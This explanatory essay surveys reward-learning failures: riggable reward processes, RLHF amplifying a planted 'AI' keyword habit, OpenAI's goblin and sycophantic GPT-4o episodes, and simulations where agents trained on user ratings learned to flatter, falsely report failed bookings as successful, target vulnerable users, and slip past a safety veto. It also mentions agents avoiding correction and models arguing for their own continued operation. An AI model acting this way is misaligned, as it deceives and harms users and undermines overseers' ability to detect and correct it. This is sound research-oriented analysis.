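A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions can reveal which reward function is right but can't affect it. Formally, each possible world *μ* must come with a fixed probability P(*R* | *μ*) for each reward function *R*, such that for every history *h* of actions and observations,

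P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*), summed over all possible worlds *μ*.

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent learns which world it is in, and that world determines the reward function. If the probability of each reward function in a given world is not fixed, the process is *influenceable*. The child's process is influenceable because there is only one possible world, and the probability of "banker" in that world would have to be 1 after asking the mother and 0 after asking the father. If the parents were certain to agree, the process would be uninfluenceable, because asking either of them would reveal the same fact.

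Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will learn. They show with a counterexample that this isn't enough protection. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets its reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets its reward if its side loses. With or without the swap, the chance of ending up with the reward for a white victory is 50%, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

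Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. If the child loses one point by asking the mother, asking the father is one point better whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. The child still asks the mother, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1.

An agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world based on the example, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent that had asked neither parent treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it could walk straight to the banker's money for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking the nearer parent and then fetching the doctor's stethoscope would have brought only 0.7. The agent learned not to ask, and its reward by its parents' standard was −0.1. It behaved much like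 the agent described earlier that walked around its user to avoid a correction. Everitt and colleagues classify that behavior in their causal diagrams as a form of tampering with feedback.

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on something the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone puts in an envelope an hour from now has a reason to write the note itself. It has no such reason if the instruction refers to the reward that someone *would* have written if nobody had switched the agent on. But the designers must specify this hypothetical case in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and developers collect feedback largely so that they can modify the reward.

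### A word that came with the better answers

A language model trained with RLHF writes the answers that its raters compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can make training reinforce a trait that the raters never wanted. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not why, so if an unwanted trait tends to appear in the better answers, the data favour the trait too.

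To demonstrate this, they built a model with such a trait. They had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answers. The good answers were accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the topic. The bad answers left the word out and told the user to do harmful things without warning. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give both kinds equally often when a prompt contained "can you". The model mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to these prompts and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

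The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. As a check, 20 crowdworkers each picked the best and worst answers for 50 prompts.

| Which answers mention "AI" | Pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 | Pairs picked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
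| Only the worse one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the version with the keyword in 76.9% of similar pairs.

A simplified reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores an answer as

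*r* = *a* × (1 if the answer is good) + *b* × (1 if it mentions "AI").

When a good answer with the keyword is compared with a bad answer without it, their scores differ by *a* (for quality) plus *b* (for the keyword). These pairs don't determine how to divide that total, because *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 fit them exactly as well as the correct scores, *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. Pairs in which neither answer has the keyword give separate information about quality, but the real reward model still assigned some of the score to the keyword, perhaps because a repeated word is easier to detect than good advice.

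Optimisation then increased the bias. On a general set of prompts, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% with both PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. The habit had therefore spread far beyond prompts containing "can you". Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with no further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4.1, also improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would have concluded that training had succeeded.

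The same procedure amplified nine less harmless traits when the researchers chose the best of several answers, including promotion of Tesla or Nike, sexist claims, and arguments for the AI's own continued operation. Amplification also occurred without the trigger phrase. In a version of the model that mentioned "AI" in good answers to any prompt, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 45.4% to 97.2%. The increase depended on the keyword's link to quality. The share still tripled, from 11.0% to 33.2%, when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, but it didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

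### Correct verdicts and a wrong reward

This result is hard to classify as either tampering or manipulation. The raters preferred helpful answers to harmful ones, as they should have. They had no false beliefs about the answers, and nobody flattered them. The model also didn't edit any code, files or scores.

Even if all the raters' verdicts are correct, a reward model trained on them can assign the wrong rewards to answers the raters didn't see. In the notation used earlier, *e*(*x*, *y*) can match *r*\*(*x*, *y*) on every answer in the dataset while the fitted reward *r*(*x*, *y*) differs from *r*\*(*x*, *y*) on answers outside it.

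This doesn't break the assumption of an unhackable channel, even though the reward model's weights belong to the channel and the agent's answers helped to shape them. Those weights changed only through the developers' own training run, which processed permitted answers and honest verdicts as designed. Locking the weights afterwards would preserve the error. So the failure isn't register tampering, despite the name Hahm and colleagues give it. It isn't evaluator manipulation either, because the work merited every verdict the evaluators gave.

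The model also had no plan to spread the word "AI", only a habit that happened to come with its better answers. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example, by contrast, knows what each parent will say and picks accordingly. The problem can therefore arise even when the agent has good intentions and the raters have good judgement.

Even an unbiased reward model doesn't always prevent bias. Hahm and colleagues took four reward models that other groups had trained, all of which preferred answers without the keyword "AI" when the content was similar. Using them to pick the best of several answers still increased the bias, because most of the model's good answers mentioned "AI".

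Biased data can also affect a model that never had the habit. The researchers trained reward models on the same preference pairs and used them to train two ordinary models. When each model's answers were at their best, the share containing the keyword had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test with a mostly ordinary preference dataset, it was enough for 5% of the pairs to favour the keyword: choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made the keyword more common.

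### Remedies that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features. The results with PPO show the trade-off. A win rate of 0.5 means the trained model's answers are no better than the starting model's.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models | 100% | Above 0.9 |
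| RRM, which adds comparisons with answers to other prompts | 67% | 0.70 |
| InfoRM, which discards information that doesn't help predict preferences | 59% | 0.64 |

They also repeated the cycle five times, collecting new comparisons from the improved model in each round. By the fifth round, the bias was growing much more slowly. Most of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so they did not train the reward model to favour it. But quality also improved more slowly.

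Detecting the habit was also difficult. Good and bad answers formed separate clusters in a model's internal representations. A statistical test for such clusters flagged 50 of 200 prompts, compared with two for an ordinary model. But only 44% of the flagged prompts contained the trigger phrase, and the test missed 44% of the prompts that contained it.

The researchers planted this habit and made it easy to learn by pairing it with answers much better than the alternative. The experiment shows a mechanism, but they call how often it occurs in practice an open question.

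A deployed example shares some of the same features. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

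The company applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. It then found many such mentions in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some playful answers contain goblins, and the model's own answers are reused as training examples.

Nobody planted the goblins, so a verbal habit can spread this way by accident. But the case doesn't fully confirm Hahm and colleagues' mechanism, because the audit compared answers that may have differed in other ways. The reward may have favoured the creatures themselves or only the playfulness that came with them. Comparing pairs of similar answers with and without the word, as Hahm and colleagues did, could show which. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but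 GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the habit too.

### Training on simulated users

Unlike paid raters, who work from instructions, users can rate an answer for any reason. Their ratings are attractive as training data because they cost the developer nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what might happen if a developer trained directly on user ratings.

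Their agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the agent's replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the agent on both groups, and began another round. They used four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the agent learned to do |
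|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful temptation, such as gambling, and likes support for it | Encourage the user to give in |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, and may give better ratings after doing it | Leave out the risks |
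| Political questions | Hints at a political view and likes agreement | Agree, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model rarely behaved badly in most settings. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The settings involve different failures. The booking agent fools its user with a false report, while the therapy agent mostly pleases a user who wants permission. In the action-advice setting, the agent affects what the user does next, which changes how the user rates the rest of the conversation. This setting is closest to Armstrong and colleagues' influenceable process, because the agent's advice helps determine what will later earn a good rating.

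Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a user, such as changes to the user's values.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Some people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction presumably wouldn't reward it for encouraging the habit, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave good ratings for harmful support, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users didn't reward such support, and their notes suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

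Simple arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating from 5 to 9 and lowers anyone else's from 8 to 3 (invented figures). Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by

0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.82,

so an agent that couldn't tell users apart would learn not to do it. An agent that can tell them apart gains 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 by encouraging only the vulnerable ones. The gain is small but costs nothing elsewhere, so training still favours it. A smaller vulnerable group would make the gain smaller and probably slower to learn, but would not remove it.

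The agent needs some clue to who is vulnerable, though not necessarily an explicit note about gullibility, since Williams and colleagues got similar results without one. A user may have told an assistant a great deal about themselves. But the assistant usually knows nothing about individual paid raters, such as those who judged answers under a time limit in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

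Targeting also hides the problem from ordinary tests. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the agent scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The benchmark questions didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The agent's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers let a trained agent reason in private before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although they had never trained it to reason this way. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the agent reaches its answers.

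### Vetoes that made manipulation subtler

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of the data safety examples. In the therapy setting, it did improve the benchmark scores, so the agent looked safer but still gave harmful advice.

GPT-4o-mini also reviewed the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. Some versions of this filter gave it a general instruction or a list of principles, another had it grade harm on a five-point scale, and another used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

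In the booking setting, the veto stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The agent instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user might then drop the request and never learn that the booking had failed, whereas they would discover a false booking by the time they tried to travel.

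The veto failed differently in the therapy and political settings. GPT-4o-mini recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the agent still learned to produce them, even though it had trained only on borderline cases that passed the review. If users consistently rate slightly worse advice above slightly better advice, an agent may extend the pattern to advice that no reviewer would accept.

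The main weakness of these experiments is that every user was a language model. The booking tool also failed every time, and Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead so reliably to better ratings. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it will. The 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, but it still depends on some people rewarding harmful advice and on the agent being able to identify them.

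### Real users' hearts and thumbs

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

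They then trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

As the weight on hearts increased, the chatbot's tone became more cheerful and its helpfulness scores fell further. Its safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained to earn hearts. People often used hearts to end a conversation warmly, and a chatbot optimised too hard for them learned to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model predicted hearts well, so the problem was mostly the choice of hearts as the target.

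The experiment shows that training on real users' reactions can shift a deployed chatbot towards whatever gets those reactions, and that giving those reactions more weight increases the shift. It doesn't show that the chatbot deceived anyone or singled out vulnerable people.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a more cautious use of such signals in Meta's social chatbots. Their main reward came from trained annotators' preferences because user reactions were noisy. They ended up using predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation only to select fine-tuning examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

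### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and other qualities. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and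 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release:

- Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Its safety evaluations focused mainly on harm that a malicious user might do with the model.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
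- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy.

OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on this change because it measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had just trained, in part, to be liked by users. An error in the reward would therefore tend to appear as a success in the trial.

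After two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account in May, it said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could now block a release even if user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

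Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when people discover the results of bad advice, as the simulated shoppers did in Liang and colleagues' hindsight training. It helps less if they never find out, or if they still enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI also planned more personalisation, to give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. That may reduce complaints about a single default personality, but an assistant that adapts to each user also has more opportunity to learn what that user will reward.

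### How far GPT-4o confirms the simulations

The case supports the simulations' most basic prediction, that user ratings can push a model towards agreement and validation. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model interfered with the ratings or the software that handled them. The model manipulated its evaluators by pleasing them, in a product that hundreds of millions of people were using.

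The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about the cause than the simulations are. Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings alone, while OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no experiment isolating the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues' results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because in their live tests, giving users' reactions more weight had a larger effect.

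The case also confirms that a model can pass its developer's tests and still behave badly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues did test for it, but their agents often passed because the tests lacked the clues that triggered the behavior. The sycophancy tests OpenAI promised to add would therefore catch a general shift like GPT-4o's more reliably than a targeted one.

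OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o falsely claimed to have completed tasks, as the booking agent did, or that it gave harmful advice to a vulnerable minority. This is weak evidence that no targeting occurred, because targeting would be much harder to see than GPT-4o's flattery, which was widespread enough for the company to recognise within days. If a model behaved well with 98% of its users, overall ratings and most people's experience would look normal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the remaining 2% would have been 10 million people.
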